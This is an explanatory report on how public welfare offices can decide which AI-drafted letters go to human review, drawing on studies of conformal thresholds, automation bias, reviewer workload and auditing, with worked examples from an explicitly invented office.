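In a welfare office, the most dangerous kind of novelty may not show in the text of a claim. If the income limit changes on 1 April, a claim made on 2 April will read much like one made in March. The office knows about the change, so it can set a fixed trigger that sends the first few hundred decisions under the new limit to human review. It can do the same for a rare type of benefit or a new version of the model.

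### Leaving only the safer cases to software

All these scores are meant to let software handle the safer cases and send the rest to people, which researchers call selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on the tradeoff between making errors and declining to decide. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system by two figures, the share of cases it handles alone and its error rate on those cases.

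Automatic detection can work well. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a model on 1,218 questions about evidence it had received, and the model got 89 (7.3%) wrong. Among the 80% of answers with the highest probability, only 2.6% were wrong. A person reviewing the other 243 answers would have seen 64 of the 89 errors (72%).

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) sets out the standard version, which a welfare office could apply to a model that recommends granting or refusing a claim:

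1. Collect 500 past claims for which officials have established the right outcome.
2. Give each claim a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right outcome. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores. For a 90% guarantee, take the 451st lowest as the threshold (90% of 501, rounded up).
4. For a new claim, keep each outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.
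5. If one outcome remains, let the software continue. If both or neither remain, send the claim to an official.

With a threshold of 0.70, for example, the software keeps every outcome that the model rates at least 30% likely. If the model rates refusal 80% likely and a grant 20% likely, only refusal remains. If it rates them 60% and 40% likely, both remain and an official decides.

The guarantee is that, on average, the outcomes kept will include the right one for at least 90% of new claims. Among the claims the software handles alone, the error rate can still be higher than 10%. Suppose the software keeps both outcomes for 500 of 1,000 claims and only one for the other 500, which it handles alone. Keeping both outcomes always includes the right one, so all 100 failures the guarantee allows could be among the second 500 claims, giving them an error rate of 20%.

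*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) draws this distinction and aims to control the error rate among accepted answers directly. An office should ask its supplier for this kind of guarantee, though it doesn't make the score better at finding errors. In a test on identity photos, *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) found that an ordinary tuned threshold did at least as well as conformal methods, but without the guarantee.

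### When the cases change

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold, as if both groups had been drawn at random from the same pool. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five models for predicting kidney disease met a 90% target on patients from the original data. On a different group of patients, the models kept the right answer for only 21% to 25%.

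That was a deliberately severe test, and a welfare office's claimants will not usually change so much in a month. But a new benefit or a factory closure can bring in many claims unlike the old ones. The office should then stop relying on the threshold until it has checked enough new cases to set a new one.

The guarantee is also an average, so results for a small group can be poor even when it holds. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested conformal methods on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The software predicted from the facts whether the court found a violation and decided which predictions to send to a lawyer. The court had found a violation in about 90% of the cases. Saka repeatedly used half the cases to set thresholds and the other half to test them.

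With a target of 95% accuracy, the tuned system handled 14% of cases alone and was right in 96.8% of them. It sent the other 86% to a lawyer, including 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong. But for cases without a violation, it missed the accuracy target in 46% of the trials, because there were too few of these cases to set a reliable threshold. A benefits office would have the same difficulty with claimants in unusual situations.

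Catching 96% of errors is only 10 percentage points better than sending 86% of cases to review at random, which would catch 86% of errors. The table shows the same comparison for the other experiments, calculated from their published figures.

| Test and signal | Sent to review | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Calibrated Evidence Inference*: probability of the answer | 20% | 72% |
| Sánchez: Fable 5, stated confidence below 90 | 31% | 61% |
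| Sánchez: GPT-5.6-sol, stated confidence below 90 | 4% | 15% |
| Ding: GPT-4.1, agreement below 80% | 23% | 29% |
| Saka: GPT-5.5's own probability, conformal threshold | 41% | 68% |
| Saka: word statistics, before tuning | 71% | 72% |
| Saka: word statistics, after tuning | 86% | 96% |

The tasks differ too much for the methods to be ranked. The methods in Saka's last two rows do not use a language model to read the cases, and the GPT-5.5 row comes from a smaller sample in which half the cases had no violation. But the gap between the two columns shows how much each signal improves on random selection. The improvement ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, so an office can't know how much a signal will help until it has tested it on its own work.

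### When a review is worth its cost

An office still has to decide how likely an error must be to justify a review. Let *p* be the chance that the letter is wrong, *L* the harm if a wrong letter goes out, *r* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected harm is *p* × *L*. With one, the office pays *c*, and some harm remains because the reviewer may miss the error, so the total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Review is the better choice when the second total is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

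*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Dividing by *r* × *L* gives the threshold: review when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

Suppose the invented welfare office is in Britain, a ten-minute review at £36 an hour costs £6, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. If a wrong letter stops a £500 monthly payment for four months, the harm is £2,000 and the threshold is 6 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000), or 0.5%. If a wrong letter only makes someone send a form again, at a cost of perhaps £50 in time and trouble, the threshold is 6 ÷ (0.6 × 50), or 20%.

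Saka derives a similar rule but assumes that review always corrects the error, which would lower the first threshold to 0.3%. Including *r* is more realistic, but it raises the threshold when reviewers are worse, so they see fewer letters. An office that gets a very high threshold should first ask why its reviewers miss so many errors.

The 0.5% threshold is also too low for most detectors to apply reliably. To be 95% sure that the error rate in a group of letters is below 0.5%, an office would have to check about 600 randomly chosen letters from that group and find no errors. Few offices will have done this for each type of letter. It is simpler to review every letter that can cost someone £2,000.

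When reviewers' time is limited, the office can rank letters by *p* × *r* × *L* per minute of review. Park and colleagues tested a ranking of this kind on their 720 answers, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by the chance of error alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and the fuller ranking selected 144. But a fixed rule using the available evidence could correct only about 43 of the first group, compared with 102 of the second. No human reviewers took part, so the result does not show how many answers people would have corrected.

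The fuller ranking achieved this by favouring wrong figures, which are easy to correct. In one run's detailed results, it sent reviewers none of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, although the study rated those errors as twice as harmful as a wrong figure. In a welfare office, omissions would probably rank lower too, because they are harder to correct. The office could give reviewers the full file and more time to raise *r* for these errors, or reserve some review capacity for them.

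### Rights that should not have a price

Under the formula, a small chance of serious harm counts the same as a larger chance of minor harm. That is reasonable when an office is choosing between two inconvenient letters, but not when the law entitles a claimant to a human decision, because that right does not depend on *p*.

Some harms have no credible price either. If an asylum refusal could send someone back to be tortured, an office could set *L* at £1 million, which would put the threshold at 0.001%. No detector can estimate a chance that small, so the calculation would only look precise. The office would be more honest about its reasons for review if it used a fixed rule that sends every such refusal to an official.

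Reviews exempt from the formula still take hours that officials could spend on other work, which is a reason to keep the list of exempt rights short and specific. The office can set aside the hours those reviews need and use the formula to divide the rest. If there are not enough hours even for the exempt reviews, the office has too few officials for the number of decisions it makes, and changing the threshold will not solve that.

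### The detector in the welfare office

Suppose the invented welfare office combines several of these signals into a detector that flags 1,200 of the office's 10,000 monthly letters, including 210 of the 300 bad ones.

| | Bad letters | Sound letters | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 210 | 990 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 8,710 | 8,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 210 of the 300 bad letters, or 70%, while 1,200 letters chosen at random would contain about 36. Of its 1,200 flags, 210 are right, or 17.5%, so officials will read almost five sound letters for each bad one. That is still much better than reviewing everything, which would mean reading 32 sound letters for each bad one. The detector is very good by the standard of the experiments above, and a real office should not assume it will get one this good.

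A supplier might describe the same detector as 89% accurate, since it classifies 8,920 of the 10,000 letters correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate. An office should therefore ask for the share of bad letters found and the share of flags that are correct, and ignore overall accuracy.

Reviewing the 1,200 flagged letters takes 200 hours, but the office has about 167. It could leave 200 of them unreviewed, using the threshold formula to help choose which. A flagged letter has a 17.5% chance of being wrong, so with a £6 review and reviewers who catch 60% of errors, it is worth reviewing only if an error would cost more than about £57. Mistakenly asking a claimant for a form they have already sent costs slightly less than that.

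About 1% of the letters without a flag are wrong, so by the same calculation, reviewing one is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about £980. If errors are spread evenly across types of letter, a letter that could stop four months of payments should go to an official even when the detector finds nothing wrong. The detector is useful mainly for letters where an error would cost between those two amounts. Above £980, a fixed rule is better.

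The detector misses the other 90 bad letters, and these are unlikely to be a random sample of the bad letters. They will include many of the errors that are hardest for these methods to detect, such as those caused by a confident misreading of a payslip, a missing document or an out-of-date file. If one of these causes affects the same kind of claimant every month, the detector will miss the error every month too. The flagged letters would not show this, so the office would learn of it only from complaints or by checking a sample of unflagged letters.

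## What reviewers catch, and how workload changes it

In the invented welfare office, the detector flags 1,200 letters a month, of which 210 contain a serious error. Reviewing all 1,200 takes 200 hours, 33 more than the office has. Suppose the office finds those hours and officials catch 60% of the errors they review. They stop 126 bad letters and approve the other 84. The detector misses another 90, which go out without review, so 174 of the 300 bad letters still reach claimants.

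The 60% is an assumption, and it matters at least as much as the detector's quality. If the detector found 80% of bad letters instead of 70%, officials would stop 18 more. If officials caught 70% of the errors they saw instead of 60%, they would stop 21 more.

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which benefits officials check AI-drafted letters against claimants' files. The best evidence on reviewing generated text comes from medicine, where reviewers are also busy professionals working from long records.

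### Doctors who consulted a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult diagnoses suggested by GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

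Physicians given sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for their reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

These averages probably understate the harm of a wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the flawed group were sound. If the sound suggestions did no damage, the physicians lost about 28 points on the three cases with wrong ones. Also, only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, while an official reviewing a drafted letter cannot ignore the draft. But the physicians' job was to solve the case, and someone whose only job is to look for mistakes may find more of them.

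Good suggestions can help a great deal, so removing the AI is not an obvious answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased answers markedly reduced the improvement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice. AI drafts may therefore both help and mislead new caseworkers the most. An office that assigns review to its newest staff because checking looks easier than deciding may be choosing its weakest reviewers.

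Review can also work very well. The literature review *For the record*, which covers research on voice tools in clinics, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician correcting a note about her own patient may remember the conversation, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. A benefits official checking a generated letter has only the file to compare it with, and errors in such letters usually fit naturally into the text.

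Evidence on how well reviewers catch omissions is mixed. *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

None of these studies reports how often reviewers catch errors in benefits letters. The welfare office's 60% figure depends on officials having the file open and time to read it, and it may be too high for omissions.

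### Older experiments with scores

Most research on automation bias predates AI-generated text and involved tools that give a score or recommendation. It is outdated as evidence about today's software, but it shows what makes people follow bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

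Experiments on public-sector decisions did not find the same deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) asked participants to judge teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this experiment or in a second one.

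In the second experiment, participants also tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, also found selective trust. Officers followed a mock predictive policing system when it agreed with their intuition. This is useful when the system is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means that a good recommendation is unlikely to correct an officer's prejudice.

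*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the largest test of professionals. It included 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. Participants knew which kind they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

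Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair and generic AIs equally. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women and Italian applicants.

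In an experiment by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), participants often overrode the AI, but not where it was discriminating. Most would also have earned more by following it every time. The Lab concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. Interviews afterwards suggest why: participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, had no feedback on whether their decisions were right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A benefits office could provide feedback and clearer guidance fairly cheaply.

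Reports on hiring give a far higher rate of deference, such as the 90% in Norton's (2026) *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The design of such studies can explain part of the difference. In a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow biased advice without passing over a stronger candidate. Following the advice was also the easiest way to choose.

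### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that many participants had no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid to get through many tasks and knew little about the questions. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weak or no evidence of the bias. This is encouraging for public offices, but the radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan were experts too, and wrong advice misled them badly.

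The difficulty of checking probably explains more. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave their participants the contradictory evidence along with the prediction, while the radiologists had to find it in an image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more when the output was harder to verify independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

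Reviewing an AI-drafted letter can resemble either task. An official is likely to object if the draft gives an income of €1,400 and the screen shows €1,100 next to it. But if the contradiction is on page 60 of a medical file, the official faces the same difficulty as the radiologists.

Generated text also differs from a score in ways these experiments did not cover. An official reviewing a score has one result to check, but a letter contains dozens of statements. Someone who corrects the tone and a date may feel that they have reviewed the letter, even if it gives the wrong reason for a refusal. Fluent language may also make a draft more convincing than a number. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly.

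### What an override rate can show

Offices rarely run experiments, but they can count how often reviewers change or reject an output. A low override rate can mean that reviewers are approving outputs without checking them, or that they are checking carefully and the software is nearly always right.

To interpret the override rate, an office has to know how many outputs were wrong. In the welfare office's flagged queue, 17.5% of letters contain a serious error, so a perfect reviewer would change 17.5% of the letters. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and leaves every sound letter alone would change 10.5%, and one who approves everything would change none. An override rate near zero would therefore be strong evidence of rubber-stamping in this queue, but almost no evidence of it in a queue with one error per thousand letters.

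A change rate that looks good can also mislead. An official who changed 10.5% of the flagged letters at random would alter 126 of them, as many as the reviewer who catches 60% of errors. On average, only 22 of the letters changed at random would have contained errors. The office can tell the two officials apart only by examining what they changed, or by placing known errors in the queue.

Clinics that use AI to draft replies to patients have unusually high override rates. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. This rules out rubber-stamping on a large scale, but it doesn't show that clinicians caught the medical errors. Many edits may have shortened the text, since the drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies. A public office should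 count changes to an amount, date or outcome separately from changes to the wording.

Editing also uses up the time that drafting saves. Research at New York University, covered in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, found that the drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, summarised in C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, found that drafts could add editing work in some cases. An office under pressure to show a time saving can easily get one by editing less.

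Much less evidence comes from government. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes an internal control office in a Brazilian health department where staff used AI to prepare legal and technical documents. The responsible official reviewed every document, and then the head of the unit validated it. The office reported no AI-related problems during the period described.

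That record could mean that the drafts were excellent, that reviewers quietly fixed everything, or that two people each assumed the other had checked. Counting the drafts each person changed would help distinguish these explanations. The same count would be valuable from asylum caseworkers, because their confidence in their AI summaries is a poor measure of how well they check them.

### Does requiring review make things worse?

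*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. All of them assume that people can do this effectively, but Green thinks the evidence is against it. Green argues that the policies can do harm even when everyone follows them.

If officials don't catch an algorithm's mistakes, policies that require human review do not stop harmful errors, but they still make the algorithm look safe. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected, and a supplier can sell a faulty one, because an official is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, both can blame the official. Researchers on automation call such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who is held responsible without having real control.

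Several of the rules in force accept a claim about human review in place of evidence about the software, though the claim itself may be untested. A US agency that says officials independently review an AI's output can avoid the high-impact label, and with it the duty to test the system. The Home Office answers doubts about its asylum summaries by pointing out that caseworkers must read the transcript.

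Green's reading of the evidence may be too pessimistic. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in their experiments, and clinicians removed most of the clinically significant errors from speech-recognition notes. These findings weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not the argument about policy. An agency that relies on review needs reviewers who are good at its particular task, and it cannot assume they are when results differ so much from one task to another.

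Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU AI Act, connects human oversight with correcting bias and with fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. A claimant who loses her housing support may reasonably want a person to hear her and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason for an official to meet her or read her objections, but not for an official to approve 200 letters a day without ever discussing them with anyone.

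The most practical reply is that the alternatives cannot catch the same errors. Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and give empirical evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This process could stop an agency from adopting a bad tool, but it cannot reveal that an approved tool left a doctor's letter out of one claimant's summary. Generative AI makes many errors like this, which depend on the particular file.

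Green's proposal would still allow case review, but an agency would have to show that review works before relying on it. That seems right, and the test need not be expensive. The Joint Research Centre's experts similarly recommended an integrated system instead of reliance on individual overseers. *Beyond accuracy* also recommends that public bodies record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Requiring democratic approval for every use of AI is harder to defend, since US federal agencies list more than 3,600 uses, but it would be manageable for the few that decide whether people receive essential support.

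Whether review legitimises a bad system also depends on what the system replaces. After review, the welfare office still sends out 174 seriously wrong letters a month. If officials made 250 such mistakes a month when they wrote every letter themselves, claimants are better off with the AI and imperfect review, but if officials made 100, the review has made a worse service look acceptable. An office that didn't count its errors before buying the software cannot know which is true.

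### When applications double

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on review as a simple condition:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* is the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. In the welfare office, 1,200 letters at ten minutes each take 12,000 minutes, which is all of the 200 hours it now has. If the number of letters or the time each one needs increases, the office must leave some letters unreviewed or review each one less thoroughly.

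Suppose applications double and the office sends 20,000 letters a month with the same staff. At the same error rate, 600 letters are seriously wrong. The detector flags 2,400 letters, including 420 of those 600. The table compares ways the office could use its 200 hours. The catch rates for five-minute reviews are assumptions.

| Situation | Letters reviewed | Minutes each | Errors caught | Bad letters stopped | Bad letters sent |
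| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the increase | 1,200 | 10 | 60% | 126 | 174 |
| Review half of the flagged letters, chosen at random | 1,200 | 10 | 60% | 126 | 474 |
| Review all flagged letters in half the time | 2,400 | 5 | 40% | 168 | 432 |
| The same, if haste does more damage | 2,400 | 5 | 20% | 84 | 516 |
| Applications also take longer to check | 800 | 15 | 60% | 84 | 516 |

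Faster reviews are worthwhile only if officials still catch more than 30% of errors, half the original rate. They might do so when the screen shows the wrong amount next to the right one. But five minutes may be too short to open the file, so they could miss almost all omissions.

The best administrative evidence on haste comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Haste favoured the applicants there, but in a benefits office it would more likely lead officials to approve the AI's draft, since that is the quickest thing to do. This would harm claimants whose claims the draft wrongly refused.

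A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, also found that people skip independent checks especially often when they have a lot to think about, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). There is much less evidence on a full day of reviewing. The physicians in Pakistan had six cases and the Joint Research Centre's participants had 12 pairs of applicants, so neither experiment shows how well an official checks the fortieth letter of the day.

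Naito cites evidence that reviewers check less when errors are rare, and miss a disproportionate share of them. Good triggers therefore have a benefit besides saving time. About one in six letters in the flagged queue is bad, so officials regularly find errors and have a reason to keep looking. If they reviewed all 10,000 letters, bad ones would be much rarer, and officials might well catch less than 60% of them. A more accurate model can also make officials less attentive, in which case halving the error rate would reduce the errors that reach claimants by less than half.

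### AI-written applications

Applications to some services are already growing, and the public's use of AI seems to be part of the reason. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge to AI. The number of requests grew in 60% of cases, and the requests became more complex in 90%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

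These figures do not show how much of the growth AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues included only surges that someone publicly linked to AI, and a few began before ChatGPT's release. The effects have also been moderate so far. Still, in 69% of cases the affected officials themselves blamed AI, and so many unconnected offices are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

When an application to the welfare office is longer, the official needs more time to check the letter against the file, as in the last row of the table. The model that drafts the letter also has more text in which to miss something.

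The growth is partly good, because a chatbot can help people use request triggers they would otherwise not know about or lack the energy to use. In the Netherlands, objections to official property valuations have become more numerous and more complex. In Britain, if many more claimants used AI to ask for human intervention, some would correct errors that no detector had found. But the staff who review flagged letters would also have to spend time answering every request, including those from people whose letters were right.

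Hiring more reviewers helps, but not for long if demand keeps growing at a steady rate. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Even a permanent 95% workload cut would postpone it by only 11.4 years. The model is theoretical. Benefit claims will probably not grow like this indefinitely, because only so many people qualify and each can usually claim a benefit only once, but objections and complaints have no such limit.

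### Deciding before seeing the draft

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, cites evidence that people rely less on bad AI advice if they must decide for themselves before seeing it. For a benefits refusal, the official would read the file, record an outcome and the main facts behind it, and only then open the AI's draft. A disagreement between the two would show that either the official or the AI had made a mistake.

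This is also one of the few remedies that could reveal an omission, because the official does not take the list of facts from the draft. But it takes longer. If deciding from the file takes 20 minutes, officials can get through 600 of the flagged letters in 200 hours, and those would contain about 105 errors. Even if they caught all of them, they would stop fewer bad letters than the 126 that ordinary review stops. The office should therefore use this method only where a mistake would do the most damage, such as refusals of housing support or asylum, and give those cases extra hours.

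### Showing sources

Explanations, a popular remedy for automation bias, did not change how much the Dutch police officers trusted the system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce the bias and occasionally make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. An official can easily check the income stated in a letter if the relevant line of the claimant's payslip is shown beside it. If the model instead writes a paragraph explaining why the income is too high, the official has to check that paragraph too.

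Sources cannot show what the letter left out, so reviewers need another way to find omissions. Work by Fox and colleagues on AI judges suggests one. When the judges simply looked for problems in a medical note, their performance on omissions was close to chance. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. The better of two versions of this method detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones.

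An office could give officials a similar list of facts from the file, starting with those missing from the letter. Software alone would still overlook most omissions, but an official who knows the benefit rules could quickly judge whether a missing fact matters. Fox and colleagues did not test how much such a list improves human review. Officials might also treat the list as complete and stop opening the file.

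### Making people give reasons

Whether requiring officials to justify their decisions makes them think depends on which decisions need a justification. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants checked AI-suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Some also had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This requirement made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

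Many offices have unintentionally built in the same penalty. An official can approve a draft with one click but has to write a new letter to reject it. The office could reverse this by letting officials reject a draft with one click and having a colleague rewrite it. It could also require officials who approve a refusal to enter the page number of the evidence that justifies it. Beck and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and officials might learn to copy the page number from the draft, so an office should try it on a small scale before adopting it everywhere.

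Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment. Attitudes mattered more than age or any other demographic factor, and participants sceptical of AI found more errors than enthusiasts. Selecting reviewers by their opinions would be awkward in a public service, but an office could at least avoid assigning all reviews to staff who campaigned for the software.

### Limiting the queue

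Naito proposes limiting reviewers' workload directly by capping the queue. Each submission's burden would be measured by features software can count, such as pages and references, and the total admitted for review would be limited. Submissions above the limit would wait longer. In simulations with assumed figures, the cap delayed the shortage of reviewers by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but in most runs this advantage disappeared if the cap's effect on workload faded within about six years.

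Naito designed the cap for patents, lawsuits and academic papers, and it is a poor fit for benefit claims. The claimants with the longest files are often the most seriously ill, so a limit based on page counts would make them wait. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already responded to 17% of the surges by making it harder to apply, for example by blocking internet addresses. Such measures are quick to introduce, but they tend to deter poorer people and those who struggle with technology. Charging a fee for a welfare application is also illegal in many places.

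Limiting what the welfare office sends out is fairer than limiting what claimants can submit. The office could require a ten-minute review of every flagged letter before it is sent, and limit each official to, say, 30 reviews a day. The evidence does not establish the right daily number, but 30 reviews would take five hours, which leaves time for breaks and difficult files.

After applications double, this rule would add 1,200 letters to the backlog every month, so the office must decide in advance what happens while they wait. If a letter would reduce or stop a payment, the payment should continue. Suppose 300 of the waiting letters would each stop €500 a month. Every month of delay costs the office up to €150,000, some of it paid to people not entitled to it. Preventing the delay would take 200 extra hours of review, which would cost €8,000 at €40 an hour. Without the cap, the office could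 avoid both costs by approving letters faster, but claimants would pay for its mistakes.

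## Auditing triggers and reviewers

A daily limit gives officials time to check letters, but the office still has to find out whether they use it. An audit has to answer three questions:

- Did the trigger fire when it should have?
- Did a competent person examine the case?
- Was the version that person approved the one the office used?

Each question needs its own test, because an office can pass two of them and still fail the third.

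### Sampling the letters nobody flagged

The detector in the invented welfare office leaves 8,800 letters a month unflagged, and 90 of them (about 1%) contain a serious error. A real office would not know how many serious errors its detector missed, so it would have to have someone check a random sample of unflagged letters against the files.

Reviewing a sample of 300 letters takes 50 hours, and the sample contains about three bad letters on average. Each letter has about a 99% chance of being sound, so there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that a month's sample contains no bad letters even though 90 went out.

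The same reasoning gives the most that a clean sample can prove. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* letters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of 300 letters has no errors, the upper limit is 1%, which would still allow 88 bad letters a month.

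A sample that does contain errors is not much more precise. Three bad letters in 300 suggest 88 missed letters a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 255. If the detector caught 210 bad letters that month, it could be finding anywhere from 45% to 92% of them. After a year of similar samples, that range would narrow to 63% to 77%.

These figures hold only if the person checking the sample finds every error. If that person catches only 60% of errors, as the office's reviewers do, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit at 1.7%. Each audit check should therefore take more than ten minutes and ideally be done by two people who do not see each other's conclusions.

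### Rare errors with grave consequences

Suppose that five of the 8,800 unflagged letters reveal a claimant's new address to a violent former partner. A random sample of 300 has a 16% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the office would have to check almost 4,000 letters, which would take about 660 hours.

A targeted sample takes much less time to check. If 400 of the letters concern couples who have recently separated, all five will be among them. Checking 180 of the 400 gives the same 95% chance and takes 30 hours. The office should still keep a purely random sample, because its guesses about where errors occur may be wrong.

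### A review step missing from the software

Auditors do not need to sample decisions made under fixed rules, since software can check every record against the rule. An Australian case shows the value of checking them all. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that a 2022 change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payment, but nobody updated the computer system. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the system cancelled the payments of 9,642 people between April 2022 and July 2024 without the human discretion the law required.

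The findings come from *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, an August 2025 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It was published more than three years after the first unlawful cancellations. A monthly search for cancellations without a recorded human decision would probably have exposed the problem within weeks. The system did not use generative AI, but any office can make the same mistake if its review trigger exists only in a policy document.

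### Override rates, response times and outliers

IMDA suggests testing whether officials really examine cases by tracking override rates and response times, and by looking for those who differ sharply from their colleagues. Offices can easily collect all three figures, but each can be misleading.

An override rate is ambiguous and also easy to game. Officials who know that managers watch the rate can raise it by rewording sentences. Counting only substantive changes makes this harder, but an official could still reject a few sound letters, and claimants would wait longer for them.

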